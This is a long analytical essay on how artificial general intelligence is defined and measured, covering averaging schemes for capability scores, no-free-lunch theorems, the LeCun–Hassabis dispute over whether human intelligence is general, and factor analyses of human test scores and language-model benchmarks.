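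In an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, a high score can fully make up for a low one. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero no matter how high the others are. The uneven machine's geometric mean is therefore 0, while the even machine's is still 50.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that includes both:

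M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For the uneven machine at p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores are five 10s and five 0s, which average 5, and squaring that gives 25. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

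| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores of 100, five of 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | about 12 |
| Ten scores of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58 here because Fourati worked from an earlier version of the scores.)

GPT-5 still scores more than three times as high as GPT-4, but it looks much further from human level than an average of 58 suggests. Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed. With the published scores, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. Fourati therefore thinks developers should work on a system's worst abilities.

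The table's figure of 16 for GPT-5 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its true geometric mean is 0, but Fourati replaces each zero with a very small number to keep the formula from breaking down. With a replacement a thousand times smaller, the same scores would have given 8.

In support of the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is close to the 6 percent it scored on another hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because percentages of different things need not match and the comparison covers only two models.

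A human example makes the choice of average harder. Suppose a blind adult scored 0 on vision and 100 on the other nine abilities. Her arithmetic mean would be 90, her geometric mean would be 0, and Fourati's final measure would put her below 40. Yet she would clearly be generally intelligent. Fourati is right that strength in one area does not always make up for weakness in another, but whether it does depends on the ability and the help available. Losing the ability to form new memories is usually much more disabling than being blind, and no formula that treats all ten abilities alike can reflect that. The example also counts against requiring 100 percent for AGI, since many generally intelligent people would score lower.

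### Which people, with which tools, on which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects to the human standard itself. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no official list of tasks on which to compare them with machines. A person with a search engine knows far more than one without. Majumdar adds that people are not fully general anyway, since they do best at the kinds of task to which their surroundings have adapted them. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun also argues that human intelligence is specialized.)

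This leads Majumdar to the wider conclusion that "this machine is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the possible tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, time and other resources the machine may use. In Majumdar's framework, a machine counts as an AGI relative to those choices if it satisfies nine conditions, including breadth, learning, robustness and well-judged confidence. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and the scoring.

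The basic point is sound, as the effect of the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula shows. But Majumdar's theorems support less than the paper claims for them:

- **Relativity.** Majumdar proves that a machine can be an AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. The proof compares a mix that consists of a single task the machine does well with a mix that consists of a single task it does badly. Nobody would use either to test generality. The proof leaves open whether the verdict would change between two broad and reasonable mixes.
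- **Fragility.** The paper says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a machine its status. The theorem actually assumes a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If a machine may fail 5 percent of tasks and actually fails 1 percent, somebody would have to replace about 4 percent of the tasks with ones it fails. A machine already on the borderline could lose its status more easily, but that is true of any pass mark.
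- **Robustness.** Majumdar argues that a machine cannot be robust if some alteration makes it do worse on any share of the tasks. This follows only if the definition tolerates no failures at all.
- **Certification.** Rice's theorem says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Majumdar concludes that no program can reliably certify AGI. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's machines have limited resources. A tester can run such a machine on a finite list of tasks and see how it does, or estimate its success rate on a larger collection from a sample.

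AGI could still be defined even if certifying it were impossible in general. Similarly, every program either eventually stops or doesn't, even though no program can determine which for all of them. A forecast that machines will be able to do every job on Nilsson's slides by 2035 has a clear meaning once somebody specifies what counts as doing each job. Majumdar gives good reason to ask people who talk about AGI what they mean, but not to conclude that they can't answer.

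Defenders of a human standard usually reply that there is nothing better to compare a machine with. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and even someone who thinks current AI is another example would probably agree that people are the least disputed one. People vary, but that does not prevent anyone from fixing a standard. Horses vary too, and engineers can still measure an engine in horsepower because they agreed on a number.

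In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose such a standard for Google DeepMind. Their co-authors include Legg, who had earlier helped to define intelligence without mentioning people. They would test ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, on tasks the machine has not seen before. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same instructions and with the same tools. The choice of tools matters because looking up a historical date tests a machine's ability to search rather than its memory. The result is a profile of the machine's percentile for each faculty instead of a single score.

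This answers Majumdar's questions about people, tools and tasks, though other answers would have been reasonable. It also shows how misleading "average" can be, since a machine above the human median on all ten faculties would do something few people can. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. In a standard statistical model where every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would.

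Some difficulties remain even with a fixed comparison group. Burnell and colleagues point out that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, which a human scale cannot measure. Davis objects that psychologists designed the tests for people and took ordinary human abilities for granted. An adult who can repeat a long list of digits backwards will probably do fairly well on other mental tests, but a few lines of code can reverse a list and do nothing else.

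## The argument that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, thinks people are not generally intelligent. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialized. Anyone who uses people as the standard for AGI seems to assume that their intelligence is general.

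A year later LeCun and three colleagues turned the remark into a full argument. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude that generality is the wrong goal for AI. Slightly rearranged, their argument is:

1. Evolution fitted human beings to a limited range of tasks, the ones that mattered for survival.
2. People cannot easily notice the tasks outside that range, so they overestimate how much they can do.
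3. Human intelligence is therefore not general.
4. No machine can do well at every possible task, because its energy, time and memory are finite.
5. "General intelligence" is therefore impossible if it means doing everything, and a misnomer if it means doing what people do.
6. Finite resources also favor specialists over generalists at any given task, so researchers should aim for specialization.

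### Whether people are specialists

People find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues explain it by evolution, since our ancestors needed to walk but not to play chess. That explanation seems right, but it does not by itself show that human abilities cover only a narrow range.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can already do many things, such as making complicated plans, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. They reply that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. The other reason is that people can learn almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They answer this with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess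 player ever. He has taken human adaptation to chess close to its limit, yet he is still much weaker than programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

But the range of things someone can do is independent of how well they do each one, and Carlsen's weakness against computers concerns only how well he plays chess. The engine that beats him can only play chess and could not discuss the game afterwards, as he can. The point about Beethoven has the same flaw, because hardly anyone who calls people general means that they can master everything.

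Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example because it concerns range. Bats do it far better than people, though some blind people learn to find their way by listening to echoes. People have also built sonar, and if tools built with intelligence count, the human range is much wider than what the body can do unaided.

The claim about blind spots is harder to assess. LeCun said on a podcast that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025). Nobody can be expected to give examples, but mathematics shows what most of them are like. If a task's input is 30 yes/no facts and its output is a single yes or no, there are about a billion possible inputs, so a complete rule for the task is a table of about a billion answers. Almost all such tables have no pattern and can only be described by writing them out. People cannot learn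 these tables, and a machine can do so only by storing every entry. LeCun is therefore right that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but this is a poor test of generality because the same is true of every learner.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem to show that total generality is infeasible. As a toy example of the theorem, suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled "yes" or "no". There are eight possible functions, or ways to label all three. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The table compares three rules for guessing.

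| Labels of A, B, C | Copy B's label | Say the opposite of B's label | Always say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
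| Total right | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

A cleverer rule would do no better, because whatever labels the learner is given, exactly two functions still fit them. Those two functions assign different labels to C, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a general version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If all possible functions are equally likely and there are k labels, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on unseen cases, which is no better than random guessing. That is half for yes/no questions and nine tenths for recognizing handwritten digits.

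If the world contains only the functions whose labels are all the same, the rule "copy what you saw" is always right, its opposite is always wrong, and "always say yes" is right half the time. Copying still works well when exceptions are possible but unlikely. If the two uniform functions have a probability of 40 percent each, and the other six share the remaining 20 percent equally, copying B's label is right about 87 percent of the time.

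Restricting the possible functions helps a learner only if the cases it has seen are evidence about new cases. If the only possible functions were "yes, yes, yes" and "yes, yes, no", and they were equally likely, the labels of A and B would be no evidence about C, and every rule would again be right half the time.

The theorem assumes a world without such evidence. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a thousand years of blue skies would then give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one. They instead assume that simple functions are more likely, much as Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight. Under this assumption, they prove that some algorithm does better than guessing. They call the result "extremely weak" because it does not show how much better the algorithm does.

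Whether one learner can do well at many real tasks therefore depends on how much structure those tasks share, which is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, and the rest of that paper's long title, tested it on networks designed to recognize pictures. They took tables of data about such things as airline delays, rearranged them into images, and trained the networks on them. Neighboring pixels in these images have no special connection, unlike those in a photograph, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new data. Goldblum and colleagues also found that language models, even before any training, give higher probability to number sequences that follow simple rules. They conclude that a general preference for simplicity suits data from many fields, so a learner does not need a separate inductive bias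 for each. (An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learner to prefer some patterns to others that fit the data equally well.)

Other no-free-lunch results do not depend on averaging. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. If those outputs form the string, the first program gets every digit wrong. The string still follows a definite rule, so a third program that contains the rule gets every digit right.

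This proves that no computer program can be a perfectly general learner. But the string is designed to defeat one particular program, and a machine could fail to predict it and still do every job that people do. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a machine that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That is true if each task needs its own share, but a person who learns to read can use the skill in both law and cooking, and the list of human jobs is finite.

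The online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs a machine that does well in every environment. But it suggests that generalizing to most environments might also turn out to be very hard. That would count against AGI, though it would need evidence beyond the theorems.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Chollet used the theorem in 2017 to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by comparing ways to predict coin flips. One method always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is ideal for one kind of biased coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible and works for a coin with any fixed bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M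 + N + 2), which is 1/2 before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads in a row. However, if the flips alternate between heads and tails, the rule continues to give heads a probability of about 1/2, while a person soon spots the pattern.

A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess, although none of them can predict everything. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, though evolution prepared neither for it, because the regularities people use to learn and plan also hold there. Most arguments about AGI require only this comparative sense of "general", and Chollet's own later definition treats generality as a matter of degree.

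### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public quarrel in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialized. He gave chess as one example, since people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

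Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well across all computable environments. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" and said that they, like today's large AI models, are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Hassabis argued that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

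Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused the two ideas. They say people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Hassabis is right to distinguish general intelligence from universal intelligence, and this is the most important point in the exchange. Problems that nobody can imagine count against universal intelligence, but most definitions of AGI require much less.

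His appeal to Turing machines is weaker. With enough memory, a cheap processor can run any program, but nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. Running a program is different from working out which program would solve a problem. Taken literally, the claim about learning is also false for any computer program, because the opposite-digit string defeats it however much time, memory and data it has. Hassabis may have meant only that such a system could carry out any computation given the right instructions. That is true of the idealized machine, but following instructions is not the same as learning.

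LeCun's side is right that finite memory and time matter more here than what is computable in principle. A person with pencil and paper could in theory work through a modern chess program by hand, but would die long before finishing a game. This rebuts one argument that people are general, but it doesn't show that they are specialists. Nor does the fact that people can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. The same is true of a pocket calculator, and people use the word "general" to mark the difference between a person and a calculator.

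### Three criteria and a substitute

Goldfeder and colleagues set three criteria for a useful definition and find that the best-known definitions all fail. A useful definition must be feasible, meaning that nothing in theory rules it out. It must be internally consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

| Definition | Their verdict | Their reason |
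|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | No finite system can be good at every computable environment |
| Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | A finite system cannot combine such breadth with such high performance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Chollet | Not consistent | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
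| OpenAI's charter | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The complaint about OpenAI's charter is fair, since the charter does not specify how to measure "most" work. The verdicts on feasibility are less convincing. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, which is useful even if no agent can reach the maximum. Morris and colleagues require performance at human level or above on a wide range of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out building a separate machine for each task and a program that sends each request to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend combining specialists in this way.

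The verdicts on consistency rest on taking "general" to mean "total", which it rarely does in ordinary English. A general practitioner does not perform brain surgery, and a general store does not stock everything. It may be wrong to call a machine that matches the mental range of an educated adult "general", but the idea of such a machine contains no contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection. They reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are general will aim too low and merely copy them. That is a good reason to consider other goals, but it does not show that matching an educated adult is an incoherent goal.

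They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. It does not need all these skills in advance, so they measure it by how fast it learns new ones. Of existing definitions, they consider Chollet's the closest to theirs, but they avoid the word "general" and reject his view that researchers should use people as the benchmark.

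Measuring how a system learns avoids some of the problems with fixed lists of skills. But a machine that can learn to beat people at any human task would be at least as general as most definitions of AGI require, and most people would probably call it an AGI. SAI is also hard to assess, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, and an assessor would have to choose how to combine learning speeds across tasks. If machine A learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and welding in 100, while machine B takes 10 hours for each, B is much faster by the arithmetic mean (10 hours against 50.5), but the two are equal by the geometric mean (10 hours each).

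### Intelligence without a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly made a related case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site, The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities with no single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Kelly places human intelligence in a corner of the space of possible minds and sees no special reason to call it general.

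In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a more careful version of this argument. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but hold that it varies along so many dimensions that any single score depends on arbitrary choices. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. Neither an obvious blunder nor a high IQ score would therefore settle whether a system has general intelligence.

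Some comparisons still make sense without a single scale. If one cook makes every dish better than another, they are the better cook, however much soup matters compared with pastry. Likewise, a machine that did better than people at every task would be smarter than people however anyone weighted the tasks. The weights matter only when each side does better at some tasks, and even some of those cases are clear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

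Kelly also makes the empirical prediction that no single machine will do everything better than humans do. He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well.

### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues use the same reasoning and have some evidence for it. When one network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and worsen its performance, an effect called negative transfer. Tasks that share a structure can also help each other. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a machine that also folded laundry could predict those shapes as well.

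AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but its success is not evidence that specialists beat generalists, because the programs it overtook were also built to predict protein structure. Mathematics offers a more direct comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 a version of its general-purpose language model, Gemini, scored 35 and reached the gold standard. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different, the technology was a year newer and Gemini had some extra training in mathematics. Still, Gemini outscored the specialists even though it could also do unrelated tasks such as translation.

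The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-4 and GPT-5 also count against a strict trade-off. Seven of the ten abilities improved between 2023 and 2025, and none got worse. A trade-off may still exist for a fixed budget, but developers can avoid it by using more computing power or better methods. LeCun himself now makes exceptions for mathematics and software development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that, outside those two fields, current AI mostly replays knowledge people have accumulated.

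Over time, general methods have replaced many specialized ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used separate techniques for images and text, and now use the same type of network, the transformer, for both. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on expert knowledge, but they distinguish knowledge from focus. They argue that even if engineers need to know less and less about proteins, a system will still gain from training only on proteins. That is plausible if the budget is fixed and training on other tasks would not improve the system's work on proteins. But they do not estimate the gain, and a small one may not justify the cost of building a separate system for each task.

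They also allow an exception that considerably weakens their claim. A broad system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each request to the part of the network best suited to it. Some large language models already work this way. But if such models count as specialized, a broad system that matched every specialist would not be evidence against the theory. A hospital with a heart unit and an eye clinic is still a general hospital, and a language model that runs AlphaFold to answer a question about a protein is likewise still general.

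### Facts or words

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun hates the term AGI but believes machines can reach human-level intelligence, according to Columbia Engineering's account of one of his talks. Hassabis also believes they can. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both said the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it. The two could agree that people can do a wide range of things but not everything, and that a machine could one day match them, yet still disagree about whether to call that range "general".

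Ordinary usage favors Hassabis on this point. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes an article by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who treat people as the paradigm of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it. They add that nobody needs an exact boundary to recognize such cases. If people learn the term from examples like these, denying that human intelligence is general because it cannot solve every possible problem is like denying that elephants are large because mountains are larger.

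Other parts of the dispute are factual, including how far skill at one task carries over to another and how much better a specialist is for the same money. The two sides also disagree about how to build such machines. LeCun thinks they need an internal model of the world to predict the results of their actions. He thinks language models alone will never be enough. According to The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind told him that a system that only predicts the next piece of text can develop complex abilities if it is large enough.

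## Whether general intelligence is one property or many

People can do many kinds of things, but this does not prove that they all depend on a single ability. Gopnik denies that they do. Many psychologists disagree, and their main evidence is a pattern in test scores that goes back more than a century.

### Spearman's correlations

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on four subjects, musical talent, and how well they could tell two nearly identical notes apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no such relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

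| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on g* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* | *0.65* |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between music and mathematics. The correlations also decrease, almost without exception, from left to right and from top to bottom. One would expect this pattern if all six measures depended on a single common factor, some more than others. Psychologists call that factor g, and they call a measure's correlation with g its loading.

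If g is the only thing two measures have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. For English and music that is 0.80 × 0.65, or 0.52, and Spearman observed 0.51. Factor analysis finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that measure that g accounts for. That share is 92 percent for classics, 42 percent for music, and about 63 percent on average across all six measures.

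Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function", though he allowed that it might be a group of functions. His main result rested on only 22 pupils, and he wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted it as a general principle. Later studies confirmed the positive correlations, but they also found that similar tests correlate more strongly than a single factor can explain. Most psychologists therefore now place several broad abilities below a general factor, called g, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. In modern sets of tests, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores.

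The factor g describes differences between people. A thousand perfect copies of one clever person would all get the same test scores, apart from luck, so there would be no correlations to analyze and no g, even though each copy would still be clever.

### Many abilities that look like one

From 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson developed a rival explanation. On his account, the mind contains a great many small abilities, which he came to call "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share bonds, even though the bonds are independent of one another.

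Say there are 100 equally important bonds, and one test draws on a random 64 of them and another on a random 36. On average the tests will share 0.64 × 0.36 × 100 bonds, or about 23. Their correlation is the number they share divided by √(64 × 36), which is 23 ÷ 48, or about 0.48. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general formula as √(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of all the bonds that the two tests use. This equals √p₁ × √p₂, or 0.8 × 0.6 here. Thomson's model thus gives the same multiplication rule as Spearman's, with √p in place of the loading.

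The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, tried a version of this model on a computer. He invented 11 tests, each of which used some abilities from a shared pool of 500 and some of its own, for a total of 2,766 abilities. He then gave 1,000 imaginary people a random level of each ability and added up their test scores. Factor analysis found a single factor that accounted for 48 percent of the variation, and a standard statistical check found no need for a second one. The simulation contained no general ability at all. (This was a lucky draw, since the average over a thousand new simulations was 29 percent.)

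Shalizi also points out that if every correlation in a table is positive, factor analysis must find a factor on which every test has a positive loading. In his tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, one factor accounted for 47 percent of the variation on average. He gets a similar result with cars, where the main factor correlates positively with price, weight, length and horsepower, and negatively with gas mileage. This factor is a handy summary of a car's size, but it isn't a mechanism inside the car. The pattern is even less surprising for intelligence tests, because psychologists tend to accept a new one only if it correlates with the old ones.

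Shalizi does not claim to have shown that there is no general ability. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but is no evidence of what time it is. He also admits that his simulation is too neat, because real intelligence tests fail the check that his imaginary ones passed.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's model assumes the general ability it is meant to explain away. Any bond can help with any test, so each one is, on this view, already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has merely divided g into parts. The objection has some force, because in Thomson's model a person with many strong bonds tends to do well at everything, and one could call their total "general ability". But that total would be a sum of separate bonds rather than a single cause of the scores. It could rise only if some of the bonds grew stronger, whereas in Spearman's theory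 a change in the one common factor would affect every score.

### What would separate the two readings

Correlations alone cannot settle whether general intelligence is one property or many. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, the philosopher Kent Johnson (2014) treats factor analysis as an example of a familiar problem in science, where the same evidence can fit more than one theory.

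The two readings do lead to different predictions. If one capacity causes the correlations, anything that improves or damages it should affect all the scores, especially those with high loadings. If there are many separate abilities, a person can gain or lose some while the rest stay the same. Shalizi points out that studies of brain damage have found many specific patterns in which some abilities are lost and others are spared, none of which factor analysis had predicted. This is good evidence for specialized parts, though a general capacity could exist alongside them.

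*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes other evidence that defenders of g cite. The g factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and g predicts success at school and at work. This shows that g is a stable and useful summary. But the g factors from two large sets of tests would also correlate strongly if the tests drew on many of the same separate abilities. Shalizi suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and nobody would think that score measured a single property.

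Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that produces it. The pattern is among the best-established findings in psychology, but the capacity is still a hypothesis.

### Factor analysis of AI models

Researchers can apply the same method to machines by treating AI models as the people and benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, as the tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this with 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed those that were too similar, which left 591. The scores correlated positively, and one general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation.

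In the same year, Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller sample, according to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor, though this factor does not fully explain the correlations between tests with related content. The two most recent analyses are Krakauer's and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

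| Study | Year | Models | Tests | Variation due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |

The studies used different methods, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but all are well above the usual figure for people. This means that the models differ from one another mostly in how good they are at tasks in general, not that they are more generally intelligent than people.

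Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", but they also describe a 2024 proposal by Gignac and Szodorai that "artificial general intelligence" should refer, as "general intelligence" does in psychology, to this pattern of correlations rather than to a level of ability. By that standard, a group of weak models could display AGI as long as the stronger ones were stronger at everything. This usage is consistent, but most people who argue about AGI are asking a different question.

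Krakauer's two figures show how much the choice of models matters. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone produces correlations between scores, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore measured how far each model's scores fell above or below the trend for its release date. The correlations remained positive, and the main factor still accounted for 77 percent of the variation.

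He also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialize. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among seven models from the following six months. The fall is only suggestive because the samples are so small.

Krakauer's argument for hidden trade-offs is weaker. When he removes the main factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests are negative, which he takes as a sign of trade-offs, for example between elementary arithmetic and advanced science. But all five tests load about equally on that factor, so removing it amounts to comparing each model's scores with its own average. A model that scores above its average on some tests must score below it on others. Five tests of equal variability would therefore have an average remaining correlation of −0.25 whatever they measured, and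 Krakauer's average is −0.24. Models that do better at elementary arithmetic than other models of their date also tend to do better at advanced science, which is direct evidence against a trade-off between the two.

### Size and training data

Even a strong common factor may not reflect a shared ability. It may instead reflect the size of the models tested. Larger language models, which have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), generally do better on most tests. Kearns argues that the main factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, however, size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

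A link with size would not rule out a shared ability, since a larger network might have more of it. But size could also improve many separate abilities at once. A rich school may have a better orchestra, better chemistry results and a better football team than a poor one, even if musicians, chemists and footballers share no skill. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. On a large set of public results, this model fits better than ordinary factor analysis and has no dominant general factor.

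Training data could have the same effect. Krakauer notes that most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to improve the models' scores on well-known benchmarks. More and better training text will include more law, chemistry and computer code, so a model's scores in all three will rise together. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise acquired in training. Chollet makes a similar complaint about skill that comes from enormous amounts of practice.

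Researchers could test these explanations more directly in models than in people. They could train models of the same size on different material, or give one model extra training in mathematics alone and see whether its history answers improve. Such experiments would provide much better evidence than correlations between finished models.

### Uneven profiles

Even if one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a model that is excellent at some things is often poor at others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which most people do without effort. Kearns cites several studies in which scores changed drastically after researchers paraphrased the questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem can usually still solve it when the names change. In Krakauer's data,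 scores for programming have almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a harder test of general knowledge, though few models had taken both.

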